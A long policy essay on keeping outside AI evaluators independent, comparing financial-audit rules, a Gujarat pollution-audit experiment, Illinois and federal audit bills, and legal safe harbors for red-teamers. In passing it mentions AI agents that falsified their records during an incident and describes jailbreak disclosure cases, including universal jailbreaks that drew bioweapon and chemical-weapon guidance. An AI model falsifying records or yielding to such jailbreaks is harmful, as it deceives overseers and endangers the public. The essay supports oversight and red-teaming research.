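Suppose an evaluator hopes to do eight more investigations at a developer and thinks one blunt paragraph would raise the chance of never being asked back by five percentage points. Including the paragraph then means an expected loss of 0.4 investigations (8 × 0.05). If the report states the same facts more mildly elsewhere, cutting the paragraph looks like the responsible choice. The evaluator may face this choice several times in one report, and the report ends up gentler than it would have been if the evaluator had never needed to return.

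Financial auditors depend on their clients for fees much as METR depends on AI companies for access, but METR can't end that dependence by refusing payment. Its staff want access because they think outside scrutiny makes AI safer, so the pressure works best on conscientious people. The pressure also recurs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) draws on access to several companies' internal models, and METR plans to repeat the work periodically, which requires the companies' agreement each time.

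The evaluator also has some power. A developer that shut METR out after a critical report would look as if it had something to hide, particularly with members of Congress watching. The August report was unflattering, yet OpenAI signed another agreement with METR less than three months later. This is decent evidence that OpenAI did not punish METR for the report, though nobody knows how it would have treated a harsher one.

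### Limits on scope and limits on conclusions

A company can limit what an evaluator examines or what it says about what it has examined. Readers can allow for a limit on scope if the evaluator discloses it. Careful readers of METR's report, for example, know that it did not judge OpenAI's safeguards. A limit on conclusions does more damage, because readers cannot tell a mild judgement from one that the company softened.

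METR had accepted a stricter limit two months earlier. When it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. This allowed OpenAI to object to any sentence, including an opinion. In August, OpenAI could only insist on removing non-public information, which was a real improvement.

OpenAI had picked the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so using them to estimate how common a behaviour was would probably have given a wrong answer. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and METR changed their "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. Many of these changes may have been improvements, but outsiders can't check. An evaluator could deposit a dated copy of each draft with an independent body, which could compare them if a dispute arose.

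### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Ten days later the company published its principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted assessors to "reach their own conclusions about the effectiveness of our safeguards". Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

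OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's arrangement looked much like contract work.

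The assessors will see things that outsiders normally can't, including unreleased models, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says they will not have employee-like access. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on their requests for more access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood before it dismissed him, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise".

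OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That answer is fair for a first attempt. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with broader access in early 2027. However, Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment and did not mention the one Altman made.

The assessors won the right to tell the public about the limits on their work. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement on this point essential. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

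### Which limits secrecy can justify

Developers have good reasons to control what evaluators see and publish. They have trade secrets to protect, and logs can contain users' private conversations or reveal unfixed weaknesses. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy too, and explores cryptographic and hardware methods that might protect both sides. METR's investigators wrote part of their first draft on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI sent it to the investigators' own accounts the next morning, so the company could have read it before they had finished.

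These reasons justify some of the limits much better than others.

| Limit | Best reason for it | What the reason justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Only 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning | Trade secrets | The limit itself, since METR could paraphrase |
| No published details of the main model's training | Trade secrets, security | The limit itself |
| No data from after 13 July | Unfixed security weaknesses | A delay in publishing |
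| No review of safeguards or planned fixes | Security | A confidential review |
| No published results on internal-only models (Transluce) | Trade secrets | Redacting particular details |
| No access to staff messages | Security, employees' privacy | Supervised searches on agreed topics |

User privacy does little to explain the August limits, because the transcripts came from tests rather than customers' conversations. Secrecy is also a weak reason for the cut-off date, because OpenAI had already shown the evaluators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and a few more days' worth would have added little risk. A better reason is that OpenAI's staff were extremely busy with their own investigation, but that is a reason to examine the later period afterwards rather than leave it out.

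The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the hardest term to defend, because outsiders have the most trouble checking those models. If METR had worked under the same term in August, it could hardly have published its report, because the model that drove the attack was internal-only. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is useful, but the public and regulators will not see them.

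The rules on talking to staff could also deter people with concerns. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI would then probably learn who had approached them, and SB 53 does not protect Californian employees who tell an evaluator about a danger. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but this does not help someone who wants to stay unnoticed.

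Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule already protects OpenAI from having careless or mistaken remarks published. OpenAI could therefore let assessors speak with staff in confidence and use what they learn only as a lead. An employee might still reveal a secret, but the assessors have passed OpenAI's screening and already handle some of its most sensitive material.

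## How financial auditors are kept independent, and whether it works

OpenAI's evaluators need the company's permission to do their work. Financial auditors have a similar problem, because the company whose accounts they check also hires and pays them. In 2002 the US Congress rewrote the rules on this relationship after the energy company Enron went bankrupt. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its misleading accounts.

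### What Enron paid Arthur Andersen

Enron was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it collapsed in December 2001. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Andersen, about $52 million. About $25 million of this was for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). Andersen also did internal auditing for Enron and helped design some of the partnerships and hedges Enron used to hide its losses. Its auditors therefore had to judge structures that their own colleagues had worked on.

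In February 2001 Andersen discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. One worry was that Enron's chief financial officer was earning money from a partnership that did business with the company. Andersen estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year and decided that it could manage the risks, as Fox News (2015) reported. The next month, Enron asked Andersen to remove Carl Bass, a senior partner who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, from his oversight role, and Andersen did.

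Enron's directors said they had known nothing about this. Senate investigators interviewed members of the audit committee, and none of those members had ever telephoned Andersen. A senator asked Robert Jaedicke, the committee's chairman for more than ten years, whether he had ever known an auditor to admit being too close to management. He said he had not, and that auditors "would not last very long if they did that".

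Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, pointed out that Enron brought in less than 1% of the firm's revenue. That was not very reassuring, because Enron made up a much larger share of the work of the partners who ran its account.

### Why an auditor worries about next year's fee

An auditor spends heavily in its first year learning a new client's business. After that it can do the work more cheaply than a rival, so it can charge a little more than its costs without losing the client. Auditors compete for these later profits by bidding below cost for the first year, a practice called low balling. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, argued that the later profits threaten the auditor's independence, rather than the low first bid, as regulators had suspected. By the time a dispute arises, the auditor has already lost the first year's money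 whatever it reports, but it can still lose the future profits if the client dismisses it.

Some invented numbers show how this works. A first audit costs $1.5 million and each later one costs $1 million. The auditor expects to charge $1.1 million for each of five further years, a total profit of $500,000, so it can afford to bid as little as $1 million for the first year. It then discovers that the client has overstated its earnings. An auditor that cared only about money would stay silent if

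d × F > q × L

where d is the chance that objecting loses the client, F is the future profit from that client, q is the chance that the auditor's silence comes to light, and L is what this would cost in damages and lost business. If d is 60%, objecting has an expected cost of $300,000. If q is 3% and L is $8 million, silence has an expected cost of $240,000, so the auditor stays silent. Now suppose the auditor also makes $400,000 a year from consulting for the same client. F rises to $2.5 million and the expected cost of objecting to $1.5 million.

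Evidence from credit ratings fits this argument. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

But a large client can also raise L, because its failure attracts more lawsuits and publicity. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that among companies in possible financial distress, auditors were more likely to warn that a larger client might not survive, which it attributed to auditors protecting their reputations. Andersen's case shows how large L can be, since the firm stopped auditing listed companies in 2002. It also shows that partners can badly misjudge the risk.

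For an AI evaluator that takes no fee, F is future access. An evaluator also lacks two things that help an accountant resist pressure. Investors can sue an accountant who approves false accounts, which raises L, and a listed company needs an auditor's signature. In the United States, no developer yet needs an evaluator's signature to release a model.

### The rules for listed companies, and their AI equivalents

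The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which also protects employees who report fraud, bars auditors from selling their audit clients bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing and several other services. In the example above, the ban removes the consulting profit, but objecting still has an expected cost of $300,000, so the auditor stays silent. The evidence for the ban is mixed. Many studies found little sign that auditors who sold more consulting were more lenient, and some economists think the extra work makes auditors better informed. Others reply that the studies were poorly designed to detect the harm. Averages across thousands of ordinary audits are also weak evidence about a rare case like Enron.

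A similar ban would be awkward in AI, because the few people who know how to test developers' models are also the people developers want advice from. For example, a strict ban would stop Goodfire from auditing OpenAI, because Goodfire already works for OpenAI's researchers. A narrower rule that nobody may judge a safeguard they helped to build would prevent the worst conflict and disqualify fewer auditors.

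Partner rotation is a limited safeguard. The lead partner must leave an audit after five years, but the firm can keep the client indefinitely, so it has the same future profits to protect. Three former SEC chairmen asked Congress to make firms rotate too, but Congress did not. If an audit firm had only one year left with its client, F would fall to $100,000 and the expected cost of objecting to $60,000, making it less costly to object than to stay silent. However, each new firm would have to spend another $500,000 learning the client's business, and would be easiest to fool during that time.

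Rotating whole organisations is hardly possible with so few capable AI evaluators, and new evaluators could miss important findings. METR learned only on its third visit to OpenAI that agents had falsified some of their records, which a newcomer might have missed. Rotating the people who lead each assessment is more practical.

Sarbanes-Oxley also bars an audit firm from auditing a client for a year if someone from its audit team takes a senior finance job there. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for waiting periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. This would stop assessors from going easy on a future employer, but the field is so small that it could leave people with few places to work, so somebody would probably have to pay them while they waited.

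The act also moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of directors whom the company pays only for serving on the board. This committee must hire, pay and oversee the auditor. If this cuts the chance of dismissal for objecting from 60% to 20%, the expected cost of objecting falls to $100,000, well below that of silence. But the committee has to want honest answers. Enron's audit committee asked very little, even though its chairman was a former accounting professor.

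AI developers could copy this rule without new legislation. For example, the committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that will receive Transluce's full findings could itself approve Transluce's staff and decide on its requests for more access.

Section 303 of Sarbanes-Oxley forbids officers, directors and people acting under their direction to coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence an auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. The SEC's Rule 13b2-2 applies even to people who should have known that their pressure could have that result. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2003, its examples included threatening to cancel an auditor's contract and trying to have a partner removed for objecting, much as Enron did with Bass. But only the SEC can enforce section 303, and the section is of little use when an auditor gives in without being threatened.

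For AI audits, the ban on misleading an auditor may be more useful than the ban on coercing one. It could cover a developer that secretly gave an evaluator a weaker model than the one it planned to release. A legislature would first have to choose a document to take the place of the financial accounts, such as the safety framework or a published risk report, because otherwise it would be unclear what the deception had made misleading.

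Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation supervised by the SEC, to inspect auditors. Every year it reviews some audits by each firm with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. It can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. If inspections raise q, the chance that an auditor's silence is discovered, from 3% to 10%, the expected cost of silence rises to $800,000. Inspections work only if the firm cannot tell which audits the board will choose. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC, partly because its staff had used stolen information about upcoming inspections to improve their files.

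The board has also tried publicity, requiring firms to disclose each audit's lead partner. *Initial Evidence of U.S. Audit Partner Identification Using Difference-in-Differences Analyses* found that any immediate effect on audit quality or fees was limited to particular measures and types of company.

An inspector of AI auditors would have trouble saying what counts as a bad audit. The PCAOB compares an auditor's working papers with detailed standards, whereas AI evaluators still disagree about how much testing is enough. But an inspector of AI auditors could check more basic things from the start, such as whether the evaluator tested the model it named and whether its conclusions match its records.

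A listed company that changes its auditor must announce it within four business days. The announcement must state whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and describe any serious disagreement from the past two years about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit. The company must also ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with this account, and publish the reply. The rule predates Sarbanes-Oxley and has two gaps. A company need not explain why it changed auditors, and replacing a partner does not count as a change, so Enron could have Bass removed without telling its shareholders.

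This rule would be the easiest of these to adapt to AI. A developer that ended an evaluator's access would have to announce it, list its disagreements with the evaluator and attach the evaluator's letter. Evaluators could then write bluntly, knowing that the public would hear about any retaliation. The rule would also have to cover reduced access and expired agreements, because a developer can get rid of an evaluator by not inviting it back.

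### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The effect of each American rule is hard to measure because Congress introduced most of them at once for every listed company. Duflo and colleagues got better evidence in the Indian state of Gujarat, where they worked with the pollution regulator to change the rules for only some factories.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The system had several of the protections that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed a certificate, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for a false report. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

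The audits were still largely worthless. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one at a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000. Some auditors were apparently writing down readings without taking them.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

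1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

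The researchers also had back-checks done at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there reported that 7% of readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant, exceeded the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors reported 73% of readings as just under the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, which rules out the explanation that the experiment attracted more honest firms.

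Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants were the ones that cleaned up. The regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for those plants.

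The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began earning bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but that comparison was not randomised. The study also lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period. The researchers tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

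The most important result for AI is that certificates, rotation and the threat of losing a licence did little when nobody checked the auditors' work. Random assignment and central payment would also be feasible for AI. Developers could pay into a fund, and a public body could randomly assign a qualified evaluator for two or three years at a time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor has to learn a complicated business. But assignment would protect evaluators only if the law also required developers to give them access.

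Back-checks are harder to transfer to AI. A second laboratory can measure the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar result, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. A second team could still repeat narrower tests, such as how often a set of jailbreaks gets past a model's refusals. Repeating 20% of six audits a year would mean repeating only about one, but because there are so few AI audits, an inspector could repeat part of every one.

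### Illinois's audits from 2028

Illinois has the first American law that will require outside audits of frontier developers. From January 2028, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require those with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could probably meet this condition by hiring a few specialists, which would ease the shortage of auditors. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor must receive all the materials it reasonably needs, without redactions.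 Its report must list any material failures to comply, assess the developer's internal controls, disclose conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature.

| Protection | Listed companies | Illinois AI audits |
|---|---|---|
| Side services | Long list of banned services | Ban on a "financial interest", which the act does not define |
| Rotation | Lead partner changes after five years | None |
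| Who hires the auditor | Independent directors | The developer |
| Pressure on the auditor | Coercing or misleading the auditor is unlawful | No specific rule |
| Inspection of auditors | PCAOB | None |
| Dismissal of the auditor | Public notice with the auditor's reply | None |

The words "financial interest" clearly cover owning shares, but they may not cover a consulting contract or free use of the developer's models, which METR accepted from OpenAI. A developer could also replace a critical auditor with a more lenient one the next year without announcing why. The act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover lying to an auditor, though not threatening one. Its whistleblower section seems to protect only the developer's staff.

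Developers may require the auditor to read materials on the company's premises and forbid it to copy them or take notes. These restrictions could prevent leaks, but they also weaken the auditor's position in a dispute, because it cannot prove what the developer showed it. They would also make later checks of the audit difficult. Financial auditors have to keep working papers, and the PCAOB could inspect very little without them.

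The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, describing and explaining each redaction as far as secrecy allows. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the redacted version. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The attorney general might obtain it in a lawsuit, but would first need to suspect that the redactions hid something. Giving a few officials the full report would be an easy improvement, since the act already exempts unredacted audit reports they hold from public records requests.

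Illinois audits are also limited because each developer writes its own safety framework, and the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has covered the required topics and kept its promises. A developer with a weak framework could pass. The penalty for skipping the audit altogether is at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For a company with annual revenue of $5 billion, $1 million is 0.02% of a year's revenue. In Gujarat, honest reports changed the behaviour of plants that faced severe penalties, but Illinois has no comparable penalties.

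### Should AI auditors need a licence?

Illinois's system may never start, because a bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create a national system and, according to BillTrack50, override state laws that impose new auditing duties on developers. The bill went to committee on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It developed from the Great American AI Act, a draft under which the director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have licensed verifiers (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

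The new FRONTIER Act bill would have a Commerce Department under secretary license "independent verification organizations" to assess developers with very high revenue and spending. PolicyRisk puts the revenue threshold at $5 billion. The verifiers would judge whether a developer's framework is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk, which is a much better question than whether the company kept its own promises. The bill includes conflict-of-interest rules and has the Government Accountability Office monitor whether there are enough verifiers. Violating its reporting duties could cost up to $1 million per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

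Supporters like the bill's flexibility. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that licensing verifiers is better than writing technical standards into law, because the standards would go out of date. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, wants verifiers to compete on their methods and lose their licences if their work fails. OpenAI also supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

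Competition could also make audits worse. If developers can choose among licensed verifiers, a verifier can win business by being lenient, as auditors did in Gujarat despite the threat of revocation. Fathom's argument therefore depends on someone regularly testing the verifiers' work. Preferably, someone other than the developer would also choose the verifier.

*The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) raises another objection, drawn from accounting. It calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight starts too late without records made as events happen and truly independent verification. The Hugging Face incident supports the point about records, since a licensed verifier would have faced the same deactivated model and falsified transcripts that METR faced.

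Anthropic circulated a rival bill under which evaluators would need no licence. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that after the bill leaked in October 2026, safety advocates objected that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company said it would revise part of it. Not requiring a licence has some merit while so few people can do the work, because a demanding licence could exclude a small research group that is better at finding deception than any accounting firm. But without licences, a regulator has no simple way to stop a careless or dishonest evaluator from working for the next developer.

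As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose that evaluators set up an accreditation scheme with several levels and specialties, so a small team could qualify for the one subject it knows well. A nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They also want standard contract terms that make it harder for developers to shop for a friendly auditor, and urgent work on alternatives to having developers pay for audits. Several of the paper's contributors know the work better than almost anyone, but they also have an interest in who qualifies, because they work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably be among the first to seek accreditation.

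Accreditation could also make audits look more reliable than they are. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the developer only at the highest. They say the top two are not yet feasible. An accredited auditor could therefore follow every rule and still miss a developer's lie, and the audit report should say so prominently.

Licensing also gives the government a way to pressure auditors. An official who wanted a favoured company to pass, or a disliked one to fail, could threaten a verifier's licence without mentioning the report. Having a separate nonprofit like the PCAOB issue licences would provide some distance from the government, though less than it seems to, because the SEC appoints the PCAOB's members and can remove them. A verifier would be safer if the licensing body had to publish its reasons and the verifier's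 reply before revoking a licence.

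## Legal protection for outside red-teamers

Licensing and central payment might protect auditors whom a developer has given access. But most people who look for flaws in a model after its release have no agreement with the developer beyond the terms of use, which usually forbid the tests they want to run. When the red-teamer in the earlier hypothetical found that a model would produce instructions for a biological weapon, she had already broken her contract by running the test.

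### Closed accounts and lawsuits

The simplest way for a company to retaliate against an outside red-teamer is to close her account. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) allow the company to suspend anyone it determines has broken its rules or could cause harm. She may appeal, but OpenAI decides the outcome. If the appeal fails, the dispute normally goes to private arbitration, and OpenAI's liability is capped at the greater of $100 or what she paid for the service in the past year. A researcher paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, even if losing the account ended a year's work.

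A lawsuit is less likely but more frightening. The company could sue her for breach of contract, though it would struggle to show that one tester had cost it much. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points to two American statutes that also worry researchers.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets companies sue people who use a computer without authorisation or go beyond what they are authorised to do. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorisation when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse access they already have. The ruling makes it harder to treat a breach of terms of service as hacking, but it does not settle how the act applies to someone who uses prompts to get around a model's refusals.

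The second is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing a technical lock on a copyrighted work. A company might argue that a model's filters are such a lock. In October 2024, the Copyright Office turned down researchers' request for an exemption. It reasoned that their difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. This is mildly reassuring about section 1201, but researchers still face the same terms of use.

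Violating either statute can also be a crime in some circumstances. In 2022 the Justice Department announced a policy that federal prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research, meaning work done solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to promote security or safety. The policy does not stop a company from suing. It is also unclear whether getting a chatbot to write a bomb recipe counts as finding a "security flaw". CyberScoop describes a newer framework from the bug bounty platform HackerOne as an attempt to extend similar protection to people who study AI systems.

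### Cases of suspension and threat

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work, most often at Midjourney, which makes an image generator. They withheld most details to keep the researchers anonymous, but described the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's 23 authors. His tests suggested that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Such suspensions come without refunds and can quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open another account.

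Midjourney's terms also warned anyone who knowingly infringed intellectual property and cost the company money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". This could worry a researcher who gets a model to reproduce copyrighted work to prove that it can.

These accounts come only from the researchers. The sample also leaves out people who were too worried to start testing, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, so it is probably better evidence of suspensions than of the chilling effect. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that some researchers fear that testing a company will hurt their chances of getting a job there.

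When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought to have the case dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. The newspaper was collecting evidence for a lawsuit, so OpenAI might well treat an academic differently, but a cautious university lawyer would still take note of the argument.

Governments can put pressure on researchers too. In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government shut down access to the model because of an alleged jailbreak. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon had found a way to make the model write "proofs of concept", which defenders often use to show that a software weakness is real. The administration then cast a security researcher in the dispute as a "radical Democrat", which no promise from Anthropic could have prevented.

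### What Longpre and colleagues proposed

The 2024 paper compared the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. For each company's main AI system, it recorded what access researchers could get, whether there was a bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws) or a safe harbor, and how the company enforced its rules. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process. The safe harbors mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as those that let someone break into another person's account. After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some research on model safety.

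The paper calls for two commitments from companies. The first, a legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research within published rules. The company would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, make no DMCA claim and waive any conflicting terms of use. The second, a technical safe harbor, is a promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise these researchers' accounts, and to restore any it closed by mistake.

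In return, a researcher would have to report flaws promptly, keep them confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and avoid disrupting systems or looking at other people's data. Protection would depend on what the researcher did, so an artist could qualify as easily as a professor.

Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues called changing this the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. They were right, because a promise that a company can withdraw by declaring the researcher dishonest protects researchers least when their findings are embarrassing. If the company had to justify its decision to a court, researchers who followed the rules could be reasonably confident of protection.

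A company's promise gives red-teamers no immunity from prosecution, and some material, particularly certain images and videos, may be illegal to generate even as a test. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) also took the idea to the US government in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointing out that Congress had encouraged bug bounties and protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

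In 2025, Longpre and a larger group followed with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, about what happens after somebody finds a flaw. They proposed standard report forms with rules for researchers, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and include a safe harbor, and shared infrastructure for passing a report to everyone the flaw affects. Shared infrastructure matters because the same jailbreak often works on several companies' models.

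### One jailbreak at two companies

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. A hypothetical case shows how much has changed since. A red-teamer with ordinary accounts at OpenAI and Anthropic discovers a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests, and uses it to get detailed answers about biological weapons from both companies' models.

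An outside red-teamer who tests OpenAI's models without an invitation breaches the company's policies as soon as she starts. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", although they allow "model evaluation and benchmarking" within those limits. The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March excludes jailbreaks. A separate private programme covers jailbreaks on biological topics, but she would have to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

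An outside red-teamer who tests OpenAI's models has her best legal protection in the company's security bounty rules. In the July 2024 version, OpenAI told researchers to report model behaviour through a web form, but it promised a safe harbor for "model issues research" that followed the rules. It also said these rules took precedence over any conflicting agreement. That wording gives her a good argument that OpenAI cannot sue her, but OpenAI could reply that its later ban on unsolicited testing shows it no longer authorises such work.

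Anthropic is more open to her report but promises her less protection. Its *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking without prior authorisation from the company, which may warn, limit, suspend or ban anyone it suspects. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) invites reports of jailbreaks by email but excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from its scope. The safe harbor covers only research "in accordance with this Policy", so it appears not to cover the work behind those reports. Anthropic also still decides "in our sole determination" whether research was done in good faith, the arrangement Longpre and colleagues objected to two years earlier.

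| What she does | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Tests without asking | Breaks the usage policies | Breaks the usage policy |
| Reports the jailbreak | Web form (2024 rules), or apply to the private programme | Email or a public form |
| Fears a lawsuit | Promise covers model research under the 2024 rules | Promise appears not to cover jailbreaks |
| Fears losing her account | OpenAI can close it, and she can appeal | Anthropic can close it, and opening another is a further breach |
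| Wants to publish | OpenAI aimed to authorise this within 90 days (2024 rules) | Anthropic asks her to wait for its written confirmation |

Neither company is likely to sue her, since suing someone who had reported a route to a biological weapon would look terrible. She is much more likely to lose her accounts. An automated system could close them before anyone reads her report, and neither company's usage rules make an exception for people who report what they find.

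She would be much better placed if she had found a way to make Claude Fable 5 help with cyberattacks. Anthropic opened a reporting programme for these jailbreaks after the government's intervention. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that anyone can submit to it without an NDA, publish once the timing is agreed, and tell other affected companies. They attribute the difference to outside pressure on Anthropic rather than to the severity of the risk, which is plausible given the timing.

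Barton-Cooper and Gleave both know the problem well, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself. But they overstate one point when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving weapons of mass destruction. By January 2026, Anthropic had a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats, though the form is not a safe harbor.

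Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) do less, excluding jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on feedback buttons in its products. SpaceXAI gives an email address for model issues. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the company a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model gave step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of liability may contribute to such silence, because acknowledging a danger creates a record that victims' lawyers could later use.

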